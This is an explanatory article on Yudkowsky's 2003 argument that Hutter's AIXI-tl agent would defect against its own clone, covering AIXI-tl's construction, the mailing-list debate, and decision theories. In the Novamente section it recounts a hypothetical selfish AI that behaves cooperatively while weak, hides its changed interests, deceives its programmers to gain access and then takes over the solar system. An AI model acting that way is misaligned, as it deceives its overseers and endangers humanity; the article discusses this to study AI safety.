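# Breaking AIXI-tl: Yudkowsky's argument that Hutter's agent cannot cooperate with its own clone

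## AIXI-tl and the challenge Yudkowsky set

AIXI-tl is an agent program that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed to do at least as well as any other program within fixed limits of length and running time. In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it would score lower than a human at a simple game of cooperation in which each contestant plays against an exact copy of itself. He held that a human would cooperate with the copy, while AIXI-tl would defect.

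Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the argument on a mailing list for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle problems of any kind. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Nobody can build it because it needs unlimited computation. AIXI-tl is the computable version, which needs a finite but enormous amount.

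### How AIXI chooses

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), first issued as a technical report in January 2003, models the agent and its environment as two programs that take turns. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The agent's only goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of m cycles. The two programs share one tape for actions and another for observations and rewards, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot read. The agent's own computation is therefore outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to make the consequences of this separation precise in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

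If the agent had the true probabilities of the environment's responses, choosing an action would be plain calculation. AIXI does not have them. In their place it uses a mixture of all the programs that could be producing its observations, and these programs make up its hypothesis class, the set of possible environments to which it gives some probability. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight: a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program for about a millionth. A program whose output contradicts the history so far drops out of the mixture. The whole rule fits on one line:

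$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is over every program q that, given the actions a₁…aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The programs run on a universal computer U, a machine that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The bracket is the total reward from the present cycle k to the last cycle m. Further left, each Σ takes a weighted sum over the responses the environment might give in one cycle, and each "max" selects the best action given everything that has happened by then. The "arg max" at the front gives the action for the present cycle.

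Suppose that only two programs fit the history. In the first, which is 10 bits long, pressing the left-hand button gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and pressing the right-hand button gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the rewards are swapped. AIXI gives the 10-bit program four times the weight of the 12-bit one, so it presses left. If no reward comes, the 10-bit program no longer fits the history, and AIXI presses right from then on.

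By construction, no other policy has a higher expected reward under this mixture. Hutter also showed that if the environment is computable, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs. Based on such results, he wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", but acknowledged that this was difficult to prove. In one of his own examples, the first action leads permanently either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In a second environment the same two actions have the opposite effects, so no agent can do well in both.

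The case for optimality has since weakened. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a standard measure of intelligence if the measure uses a different U. They also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had previously counted this property in AIXI's favor.

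### The computable version

AIXI's mixture is uncomputable. A program can approximate it ever more closely, but no one can ever be sure that the approximation has settled on the right action. The obvious fix is to keep only the environment programs below some length and running time. Hutter tried this and found the result uninteresting, because the agent was guaranteed to beat only agents that plan by brute force. He remarked that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

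Hutter therefore searched through agents instead of environments. He set limits on the length of each agent program (l), the number of computation steps per cycle (t), and the length of proofs (l_P). In each cycle, every candidate program p must output an action and a number w that estimates the reward to come if p stays in control. AIXI-tl follows whichever program has the highest w. To prevent programs from gaining control by inflating w, Hutter imposes a condition he calls "valid approximation". A program meets it if, in every cycle and after every possible history, w is no higher than the program's expected reward under AIXI's own mixture. Such a program "never overrates itself", though its w may be far below that expected reward.

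The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Before the first cycle, go through every string of length l_P and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed system of formal logic, that some program meets the condition. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l.
2. In each cycle, run all the surviving programs on the history for at most t steps each. If a program fails to finish, set its w to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
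3. Find the program with the highest w and perform its action.
4. Add the new observation and reward to the history and go back to step 2.

The program that chooses the action can change from one cycle to the next, so each candidate must be able to continue a history that other programs produced. Hutter considered this one of the construction's limits and compared it to finishing a chess game that someone else began.

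AIXI-tl runs about 2ˡ programs for up to t steps each, so each cycle takes on the order of t·2ˡ steps. With l = 20, which is less than three characters of text, that is about a million times t. With l = 1,000, or 125 characters, the factor is about 10³⁰¹. AIXI-tl must also search for proofs once, during setup, which takes time of order l_P²·2^(l_P). Because l_P is typically much larger than l, this search takes far longer than any reasonable number of cycles. A program is tl-bounded if its length is at most l and it uses at most t steps per cycle. The text of AIXI-tl is short, growing only with the logarithm of l·t·l_P, but the program is far too slow to be tl-bounded. It is therefore not a member of the class of programs it is meant to match.

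Members of the AGI list disagreed about how much the computation AIXI-tl requires mattered. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of posts on Hutter's website, one writer found the theory more exciting than practical because AIXI-tl tries every other possible program before it finds the best one. Another thought the exponent could be small enough in practice for human-level AGI on silicon.

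### What the optimality theorem covers

Hutter proved that AIXI-tl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program p that has length at most l, runs for at most t per cycle, and can be proved, in a proof of length at most l_P, to meet the valid-approximation condition. This means that in every cycle and after every history, the estimate w behind AIXI-tl's action is at least as high as the estimate that p outputs. The theorem therefore ranks agents by the expected reward that can be proved for them under the mixture, not by the reward they actually receive in a particular environment.

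Hutter listed the gaps in the theorem himself. A program may act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high w in reasonable time, in which case the theorem guarantees very little about it. He doubted that a program above a certain complexity could produce good actions without some process of justifying them, but he granted that the justification might not translate into a usable estimate. There may also be programs that never overestimate, even though no short proof of this exists.

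A later forum post, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, describes a game that seems to fall into one of these gaps. The player sees a random-looking 512-bit string and presses one of two buttons. Button 1 always pays a dollar. After either choice, the player sees a 256-bit string that SHA-512 turns into the first string. SHA-512 is a standard scrambling function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. A person soon ignores both strings and collects the dollar. AIXI-tl presumably has trouble because its estimates refer to environment programs that reproduce the entire stream of observations, including the irrelevant strings.

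### Prisoner problems

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, claimed that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment, and his first examples, "prisoner or auction problems", were games between players. He also suggested prisoner problems as toy environments in which a direct implementation of AIXI-tl might succeed. He kept the claim and its examples in the 2001 conference version. Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, quoted a message in which Hutter described a decision maker that is optimal "in any environment", assuming only that the environment follows a computable probability distribution.

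The standard prisoner problem is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose once, at the same time and without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the game looks like this, player A's payoff coming first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B. Yet if both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated.

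In Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns. A small change allows simultaneous moves, with the environment receiving the agent's action only after the agent has received the environment's response. The other player then becomes part of the environment. Hutter pointed out that this differs from ordinary game theory, because AIXI's mixture is not a second player trying to maximize its own payoff.

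In Yudkowsky's version the second player is a clone, a copy of the first that runs the same program. To put a human into the same test he used an upload, a human mind running as a computer program. An upload has some length and some running time, so one can set l and t high enough for it to count as tl-bounded. AIXI-tl should then do at least as well, according to Hutter's closing discussion, which says that AIXI-tl can do every job as well as the best agent of length l and time t, apart from the factor 2ˡ and the huge setup time. Hutter's theorem is narrower, because it requires a proof that an agent's estimates of future reward are never too high, and no human mind comes with one. One could attach a constant estimate of 0 to the upload, which is trivially valid where rewards are never negative, but then the theorem guarantees only that AIXI-tl's estimate is at least 0. The debate on the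 list used the looser claim, so a human win in the clone game would count against that claim but not against the theorem.

### The announcement and Legg's guess

The challenge grew out of an argument about AI safety. Yudkowsky was trying to persuade Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente and would also dispute the clone argument, that a designer's intuitions are a poor guide to how a powerful AI will behave. AIXI was a good example because Hutter had defined it completely, so no one could dismiss a flaw by saying that a future feature would fix it, as they could with Novamente.

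Before revealing the task, Yudkowsky said it would be intuitively fair and physically realizable, with important counterparts in the real world. He said a human would solve it through "rational cognitive reasoning inaccessible to AIXI-tl". The human and AIXI-tl would be compared only on the reward they earned, so the challenge did not test whether such an agent would be safe for humans.

These terms are demanding. Fairness rules out an environment that simply rewards humans and penalizes machines, and it should also rule out traps like Hutter's heaven and hell, where success depends on luck. Physical realizability means the contest must use AIXI-tl, which someone could run in principle, instead of AIXI, which nobody can run. And since AIXI-tl's only goal is to maximize reward, its defenders could not answer that it had been pursuing another one.

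Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, tried to guess the task. He wrote that perhaps one could give AIXI a series of mathematical statements, some of them Gödel sentences, and reward it for correctly judging which were true. A Gödel sentence for a formal system is a statement of arithmetic that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. Legg was not convinced by his own suggestion, which reminded him of the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can prove.

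Yudkowsky rejected the guess and the view of Gödel's theorem behind it. Gödel's original paper dealt with the logical system of *Principia Mathematica*. Gödel showed that *if* the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true and the system cannot prove it. This conditional statement is provable inside *Principia* itself. Nobody has proved outright that the system is consistent. People believe it by induction from experience, because no contradiction has turned up so far. So a human can deduce nothing here that a machine can't, and AIXI-tl can make the same inductive step.

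He then predicted that AIXI-tl would probably arrive at something like the rules of *Principia* over the first few theorems. The first time it lost reward over a Gödel sentence, it would switch to a more complex procedure that classed such sentences as true. In the limit, it would learn the procedure the test's designer used to mark the answers. It would learn this procedure perfectly if the procedure was tl-bounded, and otherwise at least as well as any tl-bounded human could from similar rewards.

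Yudkowsky thought humans would do rather badly. Someone who had learned to spot the self-referential construction, and had always been right to call such sentences true, would probably call their own Gödel sentence true without recognizing it, and so make it false. He expected AIXI-tl to "far outperform" tl-bounded humans in any fair contest of this sort. Since he expected it to match any tl-bounded human at learning the right answers gradually from rewards, by his own reasoning a task that AIXI-tl would lose could not be one that teaches answers this way.

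## The clone game and the replies on the mailing list

Yudkowsky posted the task to the AGI list in February 2003 under the subject line "Breaking AIXI-tl". An upload or AIXI-tl plays against its own clone in a game that rewards cooperation, the simplest version being the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky specified that the uploaded human is selfish, so kindness towards the clone could not explain a win for the upload.

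Two copies of a deterministic program make the same move when they receive the same inputs, so neither can exploit the other. With the payoffs given earlier, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An upload that works this out cooperates. Yudkowsky argues that AIXI-tl defects because it treats the clone's move as something its own choice cannot affect.

His argument has four premises:

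1. AIXI-tl uses more than t steps per cycle, so no tl-bounded program can simulate it.
2. AIXI-tl has no other way to represent "a copy of myself".
3. An upload can reason about its copy abstractly, without simulating it.
4. The same test can take either player, so their scores are comparable.

### Simulating a copy

The first premise follows from Hutter's figures, according to which AIXI-tl needs about 2ˡ times as many steps per cycle as any program it considers. A bigger computer doesn't close this gap, because doubling t doubles both the steps each program can take and the steps AIXI-tl needs, while raising l widens the gap.

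This only rules out running the clone step by step. Predicting the clone's moves may take much less computation. For example, if AIXI-tl defects in every round, a program that only prints "defect" predicts it perfectly. A candidate could even contain the clone's source code, because AIXI-tl's code is short enough to fit easily within l when l is large. The proof that the candidate never overrates itself could then use general facts about that code. The limit of t steps does not apply to this proof, because AIXI-tl checks proofs during setup.

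An upload cannot simulate itself in full either. If it needs all of its t steps to reach a decision, a complete simulation of the clone's decision would use up the whole budget. The clone would also be simulating the upload, so the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. People who face this problem instead reason that the other player has the same mind and the same instructions, so any argument that persuades one of them will persuade the other. This takes a few seconds of thought and no simulation.

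Neither a human nor AIXI-tl can simulate its own copy, so the argument depends on the second premise, that AIXI-tl lacks the abstract shortcut a human would use.

### Representing a copy without simulating it

The second premise, as Yudkowsky stated it, is too strong. The upload counts as tl-bounded, so its program, including the human reasoning about clones, is one of the strings that AIXI-tl considers. That reasoning does not affect AIXI-tl's choice, because the upload has no proof that its estimates are valid, and if it gave a constant estimate of 0, it would lose to any candidate with a higher estimate.

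The estimates must also be valid under AIXI's mixture, in which the clone's move comes from the environment. The obstacle is therefore that AIXI-tl scores every idea by a standard that treats the clone as an outside process, more than any inability to express the idea of a clone.

AIXI-tl might also learn about itself by observation. A commenter on *The problem with AIXI*, a later forum post about the agent's lack of a self-model, had discussed this with Hutter and summarized Hutter's view as he understood it. An agent with a camera can see its own hand holding a pen and read what it has written, and from this it can build a model of its own hardware. The commenter excluded the part of the machine that produces and stores the agent's actions. But that is the part that matters in the clone game, since a clone is a second copy of whatever produces the actions.

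The bare game has no camera, and AIXI-tl sees only moves and rewards. A hundred rounds of matching moves would be good evidence that the other player moves as AIXI-tl does, but not of why, since a simple device that copied each move would produce the same record.

The upload also starts with a large advantage, because it has a lifetime of experience and can understand someone who says "you are about to play against your copy". A newly started AIXI-tl has an empty history. A fair test would first give AIXI-tl a long education, with plenty of language and many examples of copied programs. After that it could presumably predict quite well what happens when two copies of a program meet. But it would still have no way to treat its present choice as also being the clone's choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent *should* treat its choice that way.

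### Whether the test is fair

Hutter's optimality theorem compares agents in the same environment. In the clone game, the upload faces an upload and AIXI-tl faces AIXI-tl. The opponent is part of the environment, so the two agents are in different environments. The table gives the row player's reward, assuming that against either opponent the upload cooperates and AIXI-tl defects.

| | Against a cooperating upload | Against a defecting AIXI-tl |
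|---|---|---|
| **Upload** | 3 | 0 |
| **AIXI-tl** | 5 | 1 |

AIXI-tl gets more than the upload in either column. (An upload that knew it was facing AIXI-tl could defect and get 1, but that would only tie.) The upload wins only along the diagonal, where the clone game compares its 3 in the top left corner with AIXI-tl's 1 in the bottom right. A defender of AIXI-tl can reasonably say that these two corners are different tasks and that AIXI-tl got the harder one.

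This objection does not apply to the game in *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, because every player sees the same kind of strings and the same two buttons. If AIXI-tl does badly in that game, the opponent is not the cause.

Yudkowsky answered that the test itself stays the same. It copies any agent it is given and pays out according to the moves, with no reference to AIXI-tl in the procedure. Goertzel objected that a fixed test able to copy *any* agent would need unlimited memory. Yudkowsky replied that a finite test covering agents up to some enormous size would still be interesting, because AIXI-tl is supposed to work for all values of l and t. After more discussion, Goertzel wrote that the argument had largely convinced him, although it was far from a rigorous proof and might still be flawed.

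A clearly rigged test is a useful comparison for the clone game. For any number of rounds n, one can list what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise, then build an environment that gives a reward of 0 whenever the player does what AIXI would do and 1 otherwise. Over those n rounds, AIXI gets no reward, while an agent that always acts differently gets the maximum. Nobody would take this as evidence of a flaw in AIXI, because one could build a similar environment for any agent whose behavior can be listed in advance.

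The clone game doesn't single out any agent like this. Two agents that would make the same moves in every situation get the same reward, however different they are inside, because their clones would also make the same moves. An agent that loses could have won by behaving differently, so the game meets what seems a sensible standard of fairness.

Hutter's theorem does not use that standard, however. Its environments respond to the actions an agent has actually taken, whereas the clone runs the same program as the agent and so responds to what the agent *would* do. The fairness objection therefore protects the theorem, but not the looser claim that the debate relied on. One list member quoted in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* had made that claim by describing AIXI-tl as provably as intelligent as any other program of limited length, within constant factors, by almost any measure of success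 based on behavior.

### Cooperating for the wrong reason

AIXI-tl has no chance to learn in the one-shot game. If the clones play many rounds, AIXI-tl could learn to cooperate without ever representing the other player as a copy of itself.

Suppose both clones have defected in each of the first n rounds. Two simple hypotheses fit this record. The first is that the other player always defects, and the second is that it copies whatever move AIXI-tl makes in the current round. Let their weights be 0.8 and 0.2, and let m be the number of rounds left, including the current one.

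If AIXI-tl keeps defecting, it expects 1 per round under either hypothesis, or m in total. If it tries cooperating once and then continues with whatever works better, there are two cases:

- If the other player always defects, AIXI-tl gets 0 in this round and 1 in each later round, for a total of m − 1.
- If the other player copies its move, it gets 3 in every round, for a total of 3m.

The expected total is

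$$0.8\,(m-1)+0.2\,(3m)=1.4m-0.8$$

which exceeds m by 0.4m − 0.8. Trying cooperation thus costs 0.8 and gains 0.4 for each remaining round. With two rounds left it breaks even, and with three or more it pays. With ten rounds left, AIXI-tl expects 13.2 from trying and 10 from continuing to defect.

The clone has the same program and the same history, so it makes the same calculation and tries cooperation in the same round. Each player sees the other cooperate, which rules out the possibility that the other always defects. Both keep cooperating until the end, for 3 points per round.

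They do so because each falsely believes the other is copying its move, when the other is working out its own. No evidence from the game can show that this belief is wrong, because the two clones always move alike. If both went back to defecting, that result would also fit the copying hypothesis.

In the opening post, Yudkowsky acknowledged that on simple problems AIXI-tl might happen to adopt incorrect hypotheses that lead it to cooperate and that later evidence doesn't overturn. He expected it to settle into a worse outcome than a human would achieve in some more complex cooperative games, but said he had not proved this.

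The two-hypothesis model greatly simplifies AIXI's mixture, which contains every program that fits the history. Some of the other programs would disrupt the cooperation. After the first cooperative round, for example, AIXI-tl might give a weight of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the other player will now cooperate whatever happens. With ten rounds left, defecting once to check would gain an expected 0.2 × 20 = 4 points if AIXI-tl could then exploit the other player for the rest of the game, and lose an expected 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points if the other player copies it. AIXI-tl and its clone would therefore both defect, and each would get 1 point instead of 3. That would refute the new hypothesis, and they would return to cooperating, each 2 points poorer. With thousands of hypotheses, the frequency of such experiments depends on the weights, and hence on the choice of universal computer.

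Also, AIXI-tl follows the program with the highest provably valid estimate instead of weighing hypotheses directly. Nobody has shown that this program would try cooperating.

The order of play also matters. In Hutter's usual setup, the environment responds after the agent acts, so it is a possible hypothesis that the clone copies AIXI-tl's current move. His adjustment for simultaneous moves rules out this hypothesis, and AIXI-tl would then need some other false belief to cooperate.

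The same reasoning supports Yudkowsky's claim in the one-shot game. With the weights above, cooperating has an expected reward of 0.6 and defecting has 1, so AIXI-tl defects. It would cooperate only if the copying hypothesis had a weight of more than one third, and it would have no later rounds in which to correct a bad start.

A small change to the repeated game shows why more complicated cases might be harder. Suppose a coin toss in each round makes one clone the giver, who can give up 1 point so that the other receives 3. If both always give, each averages 1 point per round; if neither gives, each gets 0. Uploads can see immediately that giving is the better policy for both. But the AIXI-tl clones never act in the same round and their histories differ, so they no longer run their experiments together. The first time one of them tries giving, the other receives 3 points without ever having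 given anything. That is some evidence that the other player gives regardless, which is a reason *not* to give in return. The clones might still learn to cooperate in later rounds, but they no longer have the symmetry that made cooperation automatic in the first game.

### The dispute over Novamente

When Yudkowsky first claimed that such a problem existed, Goertzel answered that he did not see one and did not believe there was one. He had also never relied on AIXI, so even a complete refutation of AIXI-tl would not obviously have threatened his plans for Novamente. He had earlier called Hutter's work "of limited practical value" in an exchange with James Rogers, who thought the work subtly misleading but said he was not free to explain why.

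Yudkowsky thought it should worry him anyway. He saw Goertzel as relying on experience to make an AI moral: the programmers would raise a young AI, reinforce good behavior and learn whatever theory they needed along the way. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it understated his uncertainty. He thought a systematic theory of AI morality might be necessary, and expected to find out by experimenting with real systems. He already had some theory. In 2002 he had proposed a specific set of values for an AI, to be instilled through both explicit programming and teaching, and had argued that values with a certain network structure were more likely to survive as the AI modified itself.

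Yudkowsky replied that some mistakes give no warning until it is too late, so experience cannot reveal whether a theory is needed. He gave the example of a programmer who believes that all morality is rational self-interest and that an AI can improve itself only at a linear rate. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation is in its interest. While the AI is weak, this is true, and it behaves well. Once it is much more intelligent than people, it realizes that cooperation is no longer in its interest. It hides this, offers to design a better antibiotic, and asks for permission to experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has converted the solar system into computing hardware. Until then, everything the programmer observed had confirmed the mistaken theory.

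AIXI was meant to be a safe way to practice spotting such mistakes. Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to agree to count it as a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity, and Goertzel had failed to notice. Goertzel could keep working on Novamente, but he would have to accept that he was not yet ready to build an AI more capable than humans. Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behavior because of it.

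Goertzel did not accept the terms. He said he had not thought very hard about AIXI and was typing his messages at about 90 words a minute between other jobs, which that week included a funding meeting and a paper on gene networks. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in spare moments was little evidence of what he and his team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought very hard about AIXI either, but said he had spotted three fundamental differences as soon as he read the definition. He held that anyone who really understood how to produce a mental ability should be able to see immediately whether AIXI had it. He argued that if Goertzel could not find the dangerous structure in such a simple system, Goertzel did not know how to build a safe structure into Novamente. He also rejected being too busy as an excuse, writing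 that nature makes no exceptions for tired and overworked researchers.

The clone game supports only a small part of this. It is some evidence that Yudkowsky could find weaknesses that others had missed in a formal system. He could not explain his unpublished theory in a reasonable time, so he offered the example as a reason to take the rest of his conclusions more seriously. But the game measures reward, while his claim about losing in practice concerned human extinction. An agent could fail at the game and be harmless, or do well and be extremely dangerous. The game also doesn't show that Novamente had the same weakness.

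Goertzel's defense also has a gap. Familiarity with a system helps a programmer catch errors that produce surprises, but Yudkowsky's selfish AI produces no surprises until the end. Years of successful experiments would have made a programmer who knew it intimately more confident.

The argument over safety continued on the list after the clone game. Bill Hibbard, another participant, had defended reinforcement learning against Yudkowsky's criticism that it could not by itself make an AI safe. In a May 2003 exchange, which Yudkowsky sent to both the AGI list and the SL4 mailing list, Hibbard criticized the Singularity Institute's analysis for neglecting the role of politics in creating safe AI.

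## Whether recognizing a copy is a reason to cooperate

Even if AIXI-tl had a perfect model of its clone and knew that their moves would match, it could still defect. Philosophers disagreed long before 2003 about whether such knowledge gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

### Causal and evidential reasoning

A causal reasoner compares the effects of its possible moves. The clone is choosing at the same moment on a separate machine, so the player's move cannot change the clone's. The usual argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore still applies. Knowing that the moves will match only lets the player foresee the poor result of mutual defection. The philosopher David Lewis defended defection on these grounds in 1979.

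An evidential reasoner treats its own move as news about the clone's. Let s be the probability that the two moves match. Cooperating then has an expected reward of 3s, and defecting has s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better when

$$3s > 5-4s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

For an exact clone, s is 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. For a stranger who thinks somewhat similarly, s might be 0.6. Cooperating would then be worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so an evidential reasoner would defect too.

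Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the two rules side by side. They add a hidden state h, which stands for whatever the agent cannot see but which affects the outcome. In the clone game, h is the clone's move. With a for the agent's action, e for the outcome and u(e) for its value, the rules are:

$$\text{causal:}\quad \arg\max_a \sum_e u(e)\sum_h P(e\mid h,a)\,P(h)$$

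$$\text{evidential:}\quad \arg\max_a \sum_e u(e)\sum_h P(e\mid h,a)\,P(h\mid a)$$

The evidential and causal agents differ only in the last factor. The evidential agent revises its belief about the hidden state based on the action it is considering, and the causal agent doesn't.

Neither causal nor evidential reasoning gets the best result in every problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal reasoners take both boxes and usually find the closed one empty. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Stroking it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but it is evidence of one, so an evidential reasoner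 refuses. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much the agent ends up with. By that standard, causal reasoning fails in Newcomb's problem and evidential reasoning fails in the toxoplasmosis problem, and they conclude that neither is the final answer. Many philosophers reject the standard. In a 2009 survey that the paper cites, 31.4% favored taking both boxes and 21.3% favored taking one.

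### Choosing for both copies

The two clones make the same choice because they run the same decision procedure, whereas the parasite in the kitten problem influences the agent's decision from outside. Logical decision theory is a family of theories built on this difference. An agent that follows one of these theories chooses as if it were setting the output of its procedure wherever that procedure runs. In the clone game, this leaves only two possible results: both clones get 3 or both get 1. The agent therefore cooperates. In the kitten problem, its procedure doesn't affect who has the parasite, so the agent strokes the kitten.

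Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same conclusion about the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1983. His principle, which he called superrationality, is that players who know they reason alike should choose the action that is best if all of them choose it. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) and the functional decision theory he published with Nate Soares in 2017 generalize the idea to predictors, partial copies and other cases in which something reproduces the agent's reasoning.

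Yudkowsky may have had part of this in mind in 2003, when he told Goertzel that AIXI's decision process could not handle "Golden correlations", a concept he had explained to only two other people. The clone game was one example, and he said that others would be much harder to describe. He did not define the term, so reading it as an early name for the logical link between copies is a guess.

The logical answer is easy to state for exact copies but hard to turn into a general formula. If a deterministic program will defect, the statement that it outputs "cooperate" is mathematically false, yet the program has to work out what would follow if that statement were true. Ordinary probability theory gives no way to do this. Everitt and colleagues noted that the link between a program and its copy does not appear in their causal graphs, because it isn't causal, and that timeless decision theory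 and the related updateless decision theory had so far "eluded explicit formalization". Ten years later, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, still left functional decision theory out of their analysis, partly because it is hard to formalize for agents that act many times.

### What kind of reasoner AIXI is

AIXI's equation has the causal form. The action being considered is only an input to each environment program, and AIXI never reweights the programs based on the fact that it is about to take that action. The programs' weights therefore correspond to P(h) in the formulas above, not P(h | a).

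The classification is an inference from the equation, because Everitt and colleagues study agents that are part of their environment, while AIXI is outside its environment. But Meulemans and colleagues make the same distinction and class AIXI as a "decoupled" agent. Such agents update their beliefs about the environment only on what they perceive, and their predictions reflect only the effects an action has within each hypothesis.

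A causal reasoner can understand its own nature. In the framework of Everitt and colleagues, all agents treat their *past* actions as evidence about the hidden state, and they differ only in how they treat the action they are about to take. Such a causal agent could play a hundred rounds, become certain that the other player is its copy, and still defect in the last round. So even if someone enabled AIXI-tl to represent a copy of itself, Yudkowsky's predicted result for the one-shot game would stand unless they also changed how AIXI-tl chooses its actions.

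### Whether the game is cherry-picked

A defender of causal reasoning can object that nobody plays against exact clones, and that with enough ingenuity one can find a game in which a given theory does badly. The kitten problem is one such game for evidential reasoning.

Everitt and colleagues reply that the structure is common, since it requires only that an agent's action be evidence about something the action does not cause. Employers predict whether employees are trustworthy, and spouses whether their partners will be faithful. These predictions are far from perfect, but with the standard sums in Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner takes one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. For AI systems the evidence can be much stronger, because a predictor may have the source code and because, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, many AI agents are instances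 of one base model.

However, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a stronger correlation than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Because the threshold is 5/7, a weak resemblance between the players gives even an evidential reasoner no reason to cooperate. Also, showing that such situations arise does not show which choice is rational in them.

A better reply uses the causal reasoner's own preferences. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal reasoner signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction, because signing then causes the million to be in the box. In the clone game, a causal player would likewise accept a fine of more than 2 points for defecting if offered the contract before the copying. The clone would inherit the same contract, so both would cooperate and each would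 get 3 instead of 1. After the copying, the player would refuse the contract, because it would then bind only one of them. A causal reasoner who sees the game coming therefore wants to become a cooperator. A defender of causal reasoning can accept this and say that making oneself irrational is sometimes beneficial, but can no longer say that the game is merely rigged.

Evidential reasoning also has an awkward consequence, which is that it can lead an agent to avoid free information. If an evidential reasoner in Newcomb's problem may look into the closed box before choosing, it declines, because it knows that it would take both boxes after seeing the contents. It prefers not to look so that its choice can still be good news about what the box contains.

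### Agents that can model their equals

AIXI cannot properly consider the clone game because its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI. Its mixture contains only environments that some program can at least approximate from below, and no program can do this for AIXI's own behavior. Adding more powerful hypotheses also makes the agent that plans over them more powerful, so the hypotheses still don't include the agent itself.

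Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way around the regress in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Allowing random answers avoids the paradox of a program that asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may give either answer.

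With such an oracle, an agent can treat other agents of its own type as an ordinary part of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues gave their agents causal decision theory and showed that they always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The clone game shows how this works. Divide the payoffs by 5 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

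$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(u(\text{cooperate})-u(\text{defect})+1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If the clone cooperates, the values are 0.6 and 1, and the probability is 0.3. If the clone defects, they are 0 and 0.2, and the probability is 0.4. Both are below one half, so every reflective oracle must answer no, and the agent defects. The clone runs the same code and asks the same question, but the calculation varies only the agent's own move and leaves the clone's alone.

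Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) extended this to agents that have to learn who they are playing against, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability to what the other players really do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that agents with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if they know the game, repeat it forever and choose optimally given their beliefs. In that equilibrium, nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching policies. It is hard to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to itself. A small set that does so consists of the policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, removes this property because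 the best response is then no longer in the set.

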